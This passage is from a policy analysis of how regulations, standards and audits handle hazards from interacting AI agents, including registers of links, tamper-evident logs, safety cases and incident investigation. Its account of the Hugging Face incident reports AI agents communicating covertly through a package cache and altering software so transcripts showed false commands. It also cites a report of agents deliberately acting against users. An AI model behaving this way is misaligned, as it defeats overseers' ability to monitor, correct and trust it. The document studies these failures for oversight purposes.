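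Operators in these sectors also monitor the whole system through a few numbers, such as frequency, voltage and share prices, and act when one crosses a threshold. The ordering loop can be monitored in the same way, because the retailer can compare orders with sales. There is no such number for agents that are bluffing, or for two agents that have gradually come to use a word differently from their owners. Somebody would first have to decide what should trigger a circuit breaker for these hazards.

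Power grids, railways and markets also differ from open AI environments in requiring permission to take part. A power plant needs a connection agreement, a train needs authorisation, and a trader needs an exchange or broker that will accept its orders. Regulators can attach duties to each of these, including duties to share data. An agent on the open internet may not need anyone's permission to contact the retailer. The retailer and its supplier could use their trading agreement much like a connection agreement, but an open environment has no equivalent. Even licensing has gaps, since grid operators in Spain could barely see the small rooftop solar systems that together contributed to the blackout.

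Most importantly, a grid, a railway network or an exchange has an operator who sees most of what happens there and can intervene without asking each participant. A marketplace for agents could have such an operator, but agents that deal with one another by email or across several platforms do not. A regulator with the legal power to stop those agents would still need a practical way to do it.

In some respects agents should be easier to manage. A company can change its agent's prompt or spending limit overnight, while a solar developer may have to replace thousands of inverters. Agents are also often safer to stop. Switching off a grid would itself cause a blackout, but the retailer can usually stop ordering for a day and lose little. If regulators did write rules for connected agents, they would therefore have less reason to take 13 years.

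## Do the newer rules and standards for AI agents close the gap?

The EU already has a law that covers AI agents, the AI Act, and several other bodies have started writing rules or guidance for them. These instruments differ in what they assess, whether anyone must analyse or test how agents affect one another, who checks, and whether they apply yet. As of 5 December 2026, the AI Act goes furthest because it contains duties about interaction with other AI systems that an authority could enforce. However, those duties start in December 2027 at the earliest and would not cover the retailer's ordering loop.

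### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates AI systems as products, and its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, or AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as medical devices. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, must manage the system's risks (Article 9), run a quality management system (Article 17), document the system and monitor it after release.

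The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model already cover them. It also calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary".

Three parts of the Act deal with interactions directly:

- The technical documentation must describe, where applicable, how the system interacts with other AI systems that are not part of it (Annex IV).
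- The provider must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse, which by definition includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems (Articles 3 and 9).
- Monitoring after release must, where relevant, include an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems (Article 72).

ISO/IEC 42001 has no requirement as specific as the Act's. The Act lets the provider decide first what is "relevant" and prescribes no method, but an authority would at least have a provision to cite.

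None of this helps with the retailer's four agents, because forecasting, purchasing, pricing and refunds are not on the high-risk list. Nannini and colleagues find that a customer-service agent mainly triggers transparency and data-protection duties unless it feeds into credit or insurance decisions. The transparency duties have applied since August 2026, so the refunds agent must let customers know they are dealing with AI. These duties protect people, so the purchasing agent does not have to tell the supplier's sales agent that it is AI. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will impose security requirements on some agents sold as software. But Nannini and colleagues conclude that no EU rule requires agents outside the high-risk group to be safe for people in normal operation before they go on sale.

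The high-risk duties are also not in force. The EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The rules for the Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were not ready after the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

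### When two agents count as one system

Suppose the retailer adds two agents that help it hire staff, which is a high-risk use. The first screens applications, and the second offers interview slots to the applicants who reply soonest. The retailer approves an agent if applicants who care for children or relatives succeed at least 80% as often as everyone else.

The screening agent passes 42% of carers and 50% of others, a ratio of 0.84. The scheduling agent gives slots to 50% of the carers who reach it and 60% of the others, a ratio of about 0.83. The retailer approves both agents, but together they give interviews to 21% of carers and 30% of others, a ratio of 0.70, which is well below the retailer's limit.

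Whether anyone has to notice this depends on whether the retailer has one system or two, which ISO/IEC 42001 largely lets the organisation decide. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would remove much of that choice. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), an Irish law firm's summary, the draft treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences an individual decision. Enzai quotes the draft as applying this to agents that "coordinate and interact through linked actions", provided those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The retailer would then have a single high-risk system and would have to address the combined result in its risk assessment.

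Under a narrow exception noted by Freshfields, another law firm, a separable component can stay outside if it does strictly procedural or preparatory work and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The retailer might argue that booking interviews is procedural, but that argument would be weak here because the order of booking decides who gets an interview.

The draft is less helpful when the agents have different owners. Some applicants may use their own agents, which reply within seconds and take all the slots. Those agents serve the applicants' purposes, so they probably would not count as part of the retailer's system. The retailer should still consider them under the Act's duties on interaction, but it cannot make their developers join a test. Article 25 requires companies that supply a component of a high-risk system to give its provider information and technical help, but neither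 an applicant's agent nor a supplier's sales agent is a component.

It is also unclear who must assess the combination if the retailer buys its two hiring agents from different vendors. Under Article 25, a customer becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, but connecting two agents might do neither.

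The guidelines will not be binding even when final. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### One finished standard and one draft

If a provider follows a harmonised standard, EU law presumes that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first such standard for the AI Act. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

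EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system, so it is a management-system standard like ISO/IEC 42001. The main difference is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation choose its own objectives, whereas the draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), equates quality with compliance with the Act's requirements for providers. The draft's contents list includes the supply chain, changes to AI systems and monitoring after release. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft requires a provider to identify which of the Act's essential requirements apply to each of its systems, then choose how to meet them.

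EN 18286 does not supply the methods. Nannini and colleagues say the planned standards depend on each other and that complying with only one is not enough. EN 18228, on risk management, matters most for interaction hazards, and it is still a draft. A provider can therefore have an approved standard to follow for its management system before there is one for finding hazards.

CEN-CENELEC's May 2026 draft, *AI Risk Management*, looks much more like a hazard analysis than ISO/IEC 42001 does. It has separate clauses for identifying hazards and for testing, including tests in real-world conditions. It repeats the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse, which refers to other AI systems. It leaves the acceptable level of risk to the provider, but the provider must set objective criteria.

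The draft would not require anyone to look for the ordering loop, even if the purchasing agent were high-risk. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and counts damage to property only when the damage can affect those. It also states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", such as a warehouse full of unwanted stock. The same loop between two high-risk agents that order medicines for hospitals could threaten health, which is a kind of harm the draft covers.

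The draft's wording may still change. Nannini and colleagues report that more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of it were under review in April. The German consultation ran until 11 November (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

### Agents that change after approval

Under the AI Act, a provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases.

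An agent that picks a tool from a documented list is behaving as planned if the provider tested and assessed such choices beforehand. The same reasoning should cover a lead agent that chooses helpers from a list of assessed sub-agents, but not one that recruits an unknown party's agent while running. An agent that updates its own model from live data may well have been substantially modified, unless the provider foresaw and tested the learning.

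The hardest case is drift, in which an agent gradually changes its behaviour by accumulating memories or combining tools in new ways. EU guidance on product law offers a test for software changes, but its drafters had discrete updates in mind, and drift has no single date on which the product changed. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals, and monitoring its behaviour against the original assessment. Without such records, they argue, a provider cannot tell drift from ordinary variation, so a high-risk agent that drifts untraceably cannot lawfully be on the EU market. They wrote this in April, before the postponement, and for most high-risk uses their argument will now apply only from December 2027.

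Even perfect records of one agent would miss some changes. The supplier's prompt edit tipped the ordering loop from shrinking to growing without any modification, substantial or not, to the purchasing agent. Of the Act's duties, the duty to monitor interactions after release is the most likely to catch this, because it applies whether or not anyone has changed the product.

### Who would check

Under the AI Act, providers assess their own systems for most of the uses listed in Annex III. The Act requires an outside assessor mainly for AI in products that already need one, and for some biometric systems. ISO/IEC 42001 certification therefore involves an outside assessor more often than compliance with the Act will.

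Authorities have stronger powers than certifiers to investigate a failure. Nannini and colleagues list the powers to demand documents and source code and to coordinate investigations across countries. An authority could read the files of two companies whose agents had failed together, whereas a certifier that audits both is not normally allowed to show one company's information to the other. The authority would probably read those files only after something had gone wrong.

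One part of the Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to assess and reduce that risk, including risks from the models' use as agents. The EU's AI Office supervises these providers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since.

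This is probably the closest any regulator has come to examining a failure like the attack on Hugging Face under AI-specific rules. The rules' reach is uncertain because most of the agents in that attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, critics complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI agents in November as one possible subject for future advice.

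### The American overlay with no text

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Nannini and colleagues, a related request for information covered prompt injection, poisoned data, agents that meet a goal as written but not as intended, and governance controls. Most of these problems can arise in a single agent.

A second NIST project names multi-agent systems outright. NIST keeps a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, and an "overlay" adapts those controls to a particular technology. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed overlays, one of them for systems of several agents. (The project used to be called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. NIST renamed it in October 2026 because an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial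 intelligence". Its subject did not change.)

NIST had hoped to publish its first full draft overlay early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. When it updated the page a year later, the only draft there was an annotated outline from January for predictive AI. The multi-agent overlay had no published text, so nobody could be assessed against it. NIST also says the overlays are voluntary, although a customer could presumably require one by contract.

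The finished overlay may not cover much of the problem either. The overlays aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Agents that exhaust a shared pool of credits threaten availability, and a sales agent that receives restricted data threatens confidentiality. But in the ordering loop, every message is authentic, unaltered and delivered to the right recipient, so a security team could apply every control correctly without stopping the loop.

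### Guidance from Singapore and Berkeley, and a certificate for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit what agents can do, keep people accountable, and test agents together as well as individually, to find problems that arise when they interact. The retailer's committee left out this joint testing. But the framework is voluntary, so companies can ignore its advice without failing any requirement.

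The same is true of the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published in February 2026. It extends NIST's AI risk framework to agents, including systems of several agents. A risk team could use either document to plan its work. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could hold a company to the advice only if the company had chosen to make it part of its own procedures.

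In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines insurance for AI agents with audits, launched AIUC-1, a standard that companies can fail. Outside testers try to make a company's agent produce harmful content, invent facts or misuse its tools, and they repeat the technical tests at least quarterly while the certificate is valid. This fixes two weaknesses of ISO/IEC 42001 audits by testing the product itself and doing so more than once a year.

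AIUC-1 covers interaction hazards much less well, because those tests can all be done without connecting the agent to another company's agent. If the retailer and the supplier both held AIUC-1 certificates, a buyer would know more about each agent than from two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but nothing about the gain of the feedback loop between them.

### What ISO and IEC have started

The international standards bodies are at an early stage. In August, ISO (2026) listed proposal 26983 for a "governance framework for managing agent trustworthiness". The proposal comes from the committee on distributed ledgers, the technology behind blockchains, rather than the committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001. Members were due to vote on it by 30 October. Even if they approved it, the proposed 36-month schedule means the standard would arrive in about late 2029. At the hypothetical rate of 35 changes a year,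 each of the retailer's agents would have changed more than 100 times by then.

ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the joint committee for information technology, mentioned no agent project in the highlights of its May meeting, though the highlights may not list every project. Two guidance documents already under way touch on agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, ISO/IEC 27090 covers attacks such as prompt injection, and ISO/IEC 42105 covers human oversight. The second assumes that one system presents its results to a human reviewer, so it is poorly suited to a case such as five agents trading overnight.

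The table compares the main instruments as they stood on 5 December 2026.

| Instrument | What it assesses | Must anyone analyse or test interactions? | Who checks | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | A system, which may contain several agents | Yes, where relevant, but with no set method | Usually the provider, then authorities | No, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
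| AI Act, models with systemic risk | A model | Providers must consider use as agents | EU AI Office | Yes |
| EN 18286 | The provider's management system | Only through the Act's own duties | As for high-risk systems | Available, but the duty it supports has not started |
| Draft EN 18228 | One AI system | Foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI | As for high-risk systems | No |
| NIST multi-agent overlay | A system of several agents | No text yet | Nobody | No |
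| Singapore's framework | An organisation's agents | Recommended, including joint tests | Nobody | Published, voluntary |
| Berkeley profile | An organisation's agents | Recommended | Nobody | Published, voluntary |
| AIUC-1 | A company's agent | Main tests can run without another company's agent | Outside auditor and testers | Yes, voluntary |
| ISO proposal 26983 | Trustworthiness of agents | No text yet | Nobody | No |

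The instruments that address multi-agent risk most directly have no pass-or-fail assessment. AIUC-1 has real tests, but they need not include a second agent. Of these instruments, only the AI Act's high-risk rules both impose an explicit duty to address interactions and give an authority the power to enforce it, and the EU has postponed those rules.

### Should rules wait until practice settles?

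There is a reasonable case for delaying any legal requirement to test agents together. Nannini and colleagues find almost no validated ways to evaluate how groups of agents behave, and conclude that providers cannot yet buy the tools they would need to prove that a multi-agent system stays within its assessed limits. If a law required joint tests now, companies would buy whatever test was available, and a bad test can do more harm than no test, as the certification of American solar inverters showed.

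The EU's experience also supports patience. Legislators set dates before the standards existed, the standards bodies missed their deadlines, and the EU then postponed the dates. Companies that had prepared early gained little. The next postponement will be easier to predict, so fewer companies will prepare.

The case against waiting is that practice may not develop on its own. A company can improve its own agents alone, but it needs the other company's help to learn how their agents respond to each other. The supplier has little reason to reveal how its sales agent reacts to larger orders if no other supplier does, and the retailer has little reason to insist if that means losing the supplier. Since neither will start the custom of disclosure, both could wait for years. A common rule solves this kind of problem, which often persists when companies rely on experience alone.

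Waiting also takes longer than it seems. An ISO project that starts now will finish in about 2029, and a regulator that waits for practice to settle will then need time to draft its own rules. Grid operators in California kept losing solar power while regulators relied on advice.

The case for waiting is strongest for setting a specific test or pass mark, since nobody knows what a good one would be. It is much weaker for requiring a company to record which outside agents its agents deal with and what the company assumes about them. That takes no new science, and the AI Act's documentation rule already requires something similar from providers of high-risk systems.

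How much harm delay does also depends on how fast companies connect their agents. If deliberate connections stay as rare as Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026, waiting a few more years may do little harm in ordinary businesses. But their evidence was thin, so a regulator that chooses to wait needs to get a better count of these connections and repeat it.

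## What would an audit that covers interaction hazards contain?

The retailer's auditors could find many of its interaction hazards with existing methods. They would have to start from the agents that affect one another, instead of a product or department, and ask for evidence about those agents as a group.

| Gap in a conventional audit | Change | What the auditor would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A company can certify one product or department | Draw the scope around the deployment | Every agent that can affect the purchasing agent, inside or outside the company |
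| Nobody has to list connections | Keep a register of agents and links | What passes along each link, and what each agent assumes about the others |
| Risk assessments can cover agents one at a time | Record a hazard analysis of the connected agents | Hazards, constraints and the manager who accepted each remaining risk |
| Tests of single agents are enough | Require tests of the assembled system | Results, with the number of different scenarios behind them |
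| "Significant" change has no definition | List the changes that trigger reassessment | Changes since the last visit, and the links each one affected |
| Agents may write or alter the records | Keep tamper-evident logs out of the agents' reach | Records from the ordering and payment software |
| Auditors may never have examined connected agents | Require competence in system safety | A team member who has analysed hazards in interacting systems |

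The retailer could adopt the first six changes now by writing them into its own procedures, because ISO/IEC 42001 auditors already check whether a company follows its own rules. To apply them to all companies using the standard, ISO would need to add a requirement. One sentence might be enough: "The organisation shall identify the AI systems that can affect one another, and shall assess the risks of the group as well as of each system."

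### The register

The register would have a row for each agent and one for each link. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own lasting identity, tied to a named person who answers for it. Agents should not share a login or use an employee's, because the records would then not show which agent placed an order. For the links, the retailer could use the graphical notation that Darius and colleagues developed, which has one type of diagram for the agents and another for how an effect develops step by step.

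A team will tend to list the links it built on purpose. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated mainly through the cache of a package repository from which they were allowed to install software. According to METR, an agent could post a message with only the permissions it needed to install a package. Few people would have listed the cache as a message channel. The register should therefore include every resource that two agents can both write to, and the auditor should compare it with records of actual traffic and report any link that appears only in the traffic as a finding.

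### Changes and logs

At the invented rates used earlier, the retailer's four agents change 140 times a year, so a full reassessment after each change is impractical. The retailer could review all of an agent's links whenever that agent gets a new model, tool or permission, which would happen 36 times a year. After each of the 104 prompt edits, it could rerun only the 100-unit forecast test.

The retailer should also count the small edits and do a full review after, say, 20 of them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes that "had looked beneficial individually" may have combined to cause the problem.

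In a typical tamper-evident log, each entry includes a code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code. If someone alters an old entry, its recalculated code no longer matches the one used to calculate the next entry's code. Someone outside the company should hold a copy of a recent code, so that nobody can recalculate all the codes undetected.

A tamper-evident log protects an entry only after it exists. Some of the OpenAI agents replaced part of the software that ran their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while another ran. Such a log would have preserved the false entry. The retailer should take its record of orders from the ordering software, which the purchasing agent can't change, and compare it with the agent's own account.

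An auditor can test the logs by picking a finished order and asking staff to reconstruct how it came about. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring how accurate the reconstruction is, how long it takes and how many handoffs the reviewers miss.

### A safety case instead of a checklist

An auditor using a conformity checklist asks whether the retailer has a risk assessment, an owner for each control and a record of its tests. The retailer could answer yes to every question and still have no good reason to believe its agents are safe together. In a safety case, the retailer has to explain why it believes they are safe together, and the auditor can challenge that explanation.

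*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. To make a safety case, a company starts with a claim about the whole system, breaks it into smaller claims and explains why the evidence supports each one. It begins the case during design and keeps it up to date until it retires the system. The paper criticises one published outline for AI that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no new cyberattack risk, with no argument connecting the two. The retailer would make the same mistake if it cited 300 clean test runs as evidence that its agents are safe together without explaining why those runs resemble real trade.

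A small safety case for the ordering loop might look like this, if the retailer first adjusts its purchasing agent to underreact by 10%:

- **Claim:** Excess orders shrink with any supplier whose agent responds within 10% of the ideal.
- **Argument:** The two agents' responses are at most 0.90 and 1.10, so the loop's gain is at most 0.99.
- **Evidence:** Tests of the purchasing agent's response, the clause in the trading agreement that limits the supplier's, and nightly records of orders and sales.

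The auditor might then ask what happens if the supplier's agent breaks the clause and responds at 1.15. The gain would be 1.035, and an excess of 100 units would take 12 nights to reach an alert set at 150. The retailer could lower the alert threshold or accept the delay. British safety regulation uses the test of whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when reducing the risk further would take money or effort grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A named person has to make that decision and take responsibility for the remaining risk.

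The retailer can build much of the argument from an STPA, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes how to do this. But people can treat a safety case as a formality too, as they did with the Nimrod's, and engineers call the result "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting a safety case by stage of a model's development, because the stages affect one another. Writing a separate safety case for each agent would have the same flaw, because the agents affect one another too.

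### Which findings expose the retailer's loops

The difference between the two audits is easiest to see in the evidence that would satisfy each.

| Subject | Evidence that could satisfy a conventional audit | Evidence the extended audit would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | A report showing forecasts within 10% of sales | The same report, plus expected sales at the list price |
| Prices | A log showing every price within 15% of list | What else changes when a price falls |
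| Orders | A log showing every order below €50,000 | Orders against sales for each product over time, and the highest possible gain of each loop |
| Refunds | A log showing every refund below €200 | What each customer paid after discounts and refunds |
| Supplier | A signed trading agreement | Limits on its agent's response, notices of changes and joint test results |

One of the retailer's loops involves only its own agents. Suppose it sells 250 units a week of a product that costs €80 and lists at €100, and aims to hold four weeks' sales, or 1,000 units. A customer returns 100 units, bringing stock to 1,100. The pricing agent cuts the price by 5% until stock is back to 1,000, and sales rise by 10% to 275 a week. That night the forecasting agent correctly predicts 275 a week. The purchasing agent raises its four-week target to 1,100 units, so it replaces every unit sold. Stock stays at 1,100,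 the discount never ends, and weekly profit falls from €5,000 to €4,125.

A conventional auditor would see an accurate forecast, four weeks' stock and a price well within its limit. With the register, an auditor can trace a loop in which prices affect the forecast, the forecast affects orders, orders affect stock, and stock affects prices. The auditor can then compare the assumptions behind each agent's rules and report any mismatch as a finding. Here, the pricing agent's rule is based on the assumption that a price cut will reduce stock, but the purchasing agent restocks whatever the cut helps to sell. The retailer could fix this by basing the stock target on expected sales at the list price.

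The ordering loop calls for a different finding because the supplier holds half of the information. If the retailer has not adjusted its purchasing agent and the trading agreement lets the sales agent respond anywhere within 10% of the ideal, the gain could be anywhere from 0.99 to 1.21. The auditor can therefore record that the retailer has no evidence that excess orders die away, without learning how the sales agent actually responds. This finding is even easier to write if the agreement sets no limit.

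### When one company governs all the agents

The retailer's internal auditor could do most of this for the retailer's own four agents. The auditor can read every prompt and log, run the agents together, and plant hazards to see whether staff find them. The main condition is that the auditor does not report to the teams that run the agents.

Better records will not settle every question of responsibility. Reid and colleagues distinguish failures with incomplete records, failures whose decisive step is hard to identify, and failures that have no decisive step because the harm came from many reasonable actions. The endless discount is of the third kind, so the retailer should decide in advance who answers for the connected agents as a group, and the auditor should check that this person has the authority to change any of them. A similar remedy helped most in the sepsis experiment, which gave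 one programmer agent authority over the whole program's safety.

Agents with very broad jobs are harder to audit. Reid and colleagues report that many never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors will not sign off on behaviour that nobody can list in advance. They suggest that people could instead approve an agent's plans, or let it build up a record as an apprentice does, though nobody can hold an agent to account as they would an apprentice. A spending cap enforced by software is another partial solution, because an assessor can rely on it without predicting what the purchasing agent will do.

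### Between the retailer and its supplier

Suppose the retailer's records show an order for 400 units and the supplier's show 4,000. Neither company can establish from its own records where the number changed. Reid and colleagues propose that each company keep its own log segments and sign them with a cryptographic key. The other company can check the signature but cannot forge it. An investigator could then join the two logs at the message and see whose log first shows the extra zero. The signature commits a company to its account but does not prove that a recorded action happened, so two companies could still agree to falsify their logs.

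The logs also need a shared identity system that ties each agent to a company the other side can verify. Without it, the trail could end at an agent that belongs to neither company. Reid and colleagues warn that rival vendors may build identity systems that don't work together, and no institution has clearly taken on the job of connecting them.

Verifying an agent's identity does not show what it is authorised to do. In another of their examples, a buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then notices the mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, several days earlier, so it closes a deal above the new limit, which the buyer can't undo alone. An auditor should ask whether agents check their authority again immediately before they commit the company, and whether a cooling-off period follows.

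Someone has to run the joint tests of the two agents and act on the results, so the companies could name one body responsible for the whole arrangement. This might be the operator of the marketplace they trade through, if there is one, or a firm they appoint together. It would keep the register of links between the companies, be told of changes on both sides and have the power to pause trade between the agents. After a failure, it would lead the inquiry under a plan both companies had already accepted.

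That body could also hire the auditor. If both companies consented in writing, the auditor could read both sets of files, which a certifier working for one of them normally can't. This would be a lot to set up for one retailer and one supplier, but a marketplace with hundreds of traders could spread the cost among them.

### In open environments

If the purchasing agent deals with any seller it finds online, an auditor can still examine what the retailer controls. The most useful question is what an unknown agent could get the purchasing agent to do. The auditor can check spending limits, try to trick the purchasing agent, and confirm that it can't pass on confidential data.

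No audit of the retailer can establish who is behind the unknown agents, or even how many parties there are. Reid and colleagues describe a Sybil attack, in which one agent registers many identities and uses them to recommend itself. The retailer's agent would see many satisfied customers that were all identities controlled by the seller. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 agents each.

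Public infrastructure might help with this. The technical standards for verifiable agent credentials are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues them. Reid and colleagues compare this to website encryption before Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service whose certificates became nearly universal. They think a government-funded standards body might be best placed to do the same for agents, but none has taken this on. Such a body would also need a reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid, which doesn't yet exist. Short-lived credentials avoid this problem but work poorly for long-running agents.

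Regulators could go further and require a verified identity before an agent can make a binding purchase. People who run agents on their own computers might ignore the rule, but the retailer could then refuse to deal with them. A verified identity would give the retailer someone to complain to or sue, but it would not reveal that thousands of honest agents were about to switch sellers at once. Only someone with data from many platforms could see that, and in an open environment nobody is responsible for watching for it.

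### Investigating failures afterwards

In July 2026, soon after the attack on Hugging Face became public, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants investigators to establish what the agents did and why, whether they colluded or deceived people, how training produced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

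METR's own investigation at OpenAI shows how far practice is from the proposal.

| Access that METR's proposal calls for | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to recreate the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with some activity missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
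| Ability to search the training data | None; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, for which it supplied about 285 transcripts. It invited the investigators back twice and gave them far more data after they pointed out gaps. METR praised OpenAI for this, but a less willing company could have stopped after two days.

Investigators also depend on the records companies keep. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs for an agent's model and its other software, details of its tools, and a log of changes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the identity used for each tool call, which can show whether an agent got around its access controls. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers had agreements under which their vendor kept nothing.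 Investigators can fully reconstruct a conversation between two companies' agents only while both companies still have their logs. If the retailer keeps its logs for a year and the supplier for 30 days, nobody can fully reconstruct a conversation from two months ago.

US lawmakers have proposed requiring AI companies to report incidents. A draft of the AI Kill Switch Act would require them to report within 15 days and preserve model weights and telemetry, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*. But incidents generally count only if they happen outside structured testing, so the attack on Hugging Face might not trigger the draft's shutdown powers. The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from AI, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, so it would not cover the retailer. A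 separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give AI companies seven days to notify the Commerce Department of certain dangerous incidents. Its sponsor, Representative Nathaniel Moran, described it as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS. Because these proposals concern AI developers, an inquiry into how two ordinary companies' agents failed together would still need the companies' consent or another law.

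### What it would cost

A small firm with one chatbot and no links to other agents would only need to fill in one row of the register and check from time to time that customers had not begun sending their own agents.

The retailer would have more to do. If it spends 8 hours a year on the register, 20 on the STPA questions and 2 on each of the 36 reviews, at €60 an hour, the work costs €6,000. Three extra auditor days at €1,500 each bring the total to €10,500 a year, not counting any testing. One order that is 420 units too large ties up €33,600 at €80 a unit, and if the retailer sells the stock at a quarter below cost, it loses €8,400. The extra work would have to prevent five such orders every four years to pay for itself. This is plausible for a company with 300 products but much less so for a corner shop, so the depth of the audit should depend on how much harm the connected agents could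 do. Vendors could also lower the cost by supplying a standard list of each agent's assumptions.

Finding qualified auditors may be harder than paying them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that the UK had 524 AI assurance companies in 2024, but that independent third-party firms were a fairly small part of the market. Few auditors are likely to have experience with both language models and system safety.

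### Secrecy and independence

Companies will worry about revealing trade secrets, but an auditor can often answer the safety question without passing on the details. The retailer and the supplier could each give a shared auditor their agent's response figure, and the auditor could report only whether the gain is below 1. If it isn't, the retailer can still work out from its own figure of 1.10 that the supplier's is at least 0.91. For incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest redacted reports by default, with fuller logs available to investigators on request.

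Lawyers may give a different reason for keeping quiet, which is that incident reports could invite lawsuits. Thierer, a critic of disclosure rules, gives this warning in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. Jeanmarie, of the Future Society, replies that a well-designed system reduces that risk, because companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably. They could both be right, since a hazard log helps a company's case only if the company fixed the hazards it recorded, and hurts it otherwise.

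The retailer also chooses and pays its certifier, so the certifier has a reason not to be the strictest on the market. A marketplace operator or regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. That would remove one source of pressure, but METR's experience suggests that others would remain. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It said its work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and worry about discouraging future invitations affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less need to worry about being invited back. Public Citizen's open letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), asks Congress to consider independent oversight.

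### False confidence and immature methods

A more demanding audit could make customers too confident, particularly if its certificate looks like the old one. The certificate should list which links the auditors examined, which they could not examine, and which agent versions they tested. A buyer who reads "supplier's sales agent: not examined" is less likely to assume that someone has checked that agent. The certificate should lapse if the retailer makes a listed change without reassessing it.

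Another risk is that current methods become fixed rules. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that AI agents lack all three. It proposes a reusable template adapted to AI. A template would save work, but companies might fill it in without thinking, and regulators might be slow to replace it.

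Feakins and colleagues oppose turning safety cases into fixed standards. They favour regulation that sets goals and lets each company argue how it meets them. A standard for connected agents could require companies to list the links, find the loops and give evidence that each loop is stable or that someone can stop it in time, but leave the method to them. Two auditors could then judge the same evidence differently, though, and a company could shop around for the more lenient one. Accreditation bodies could limit this by giving certifiers the same sample case with known hazards and comparing what they find.
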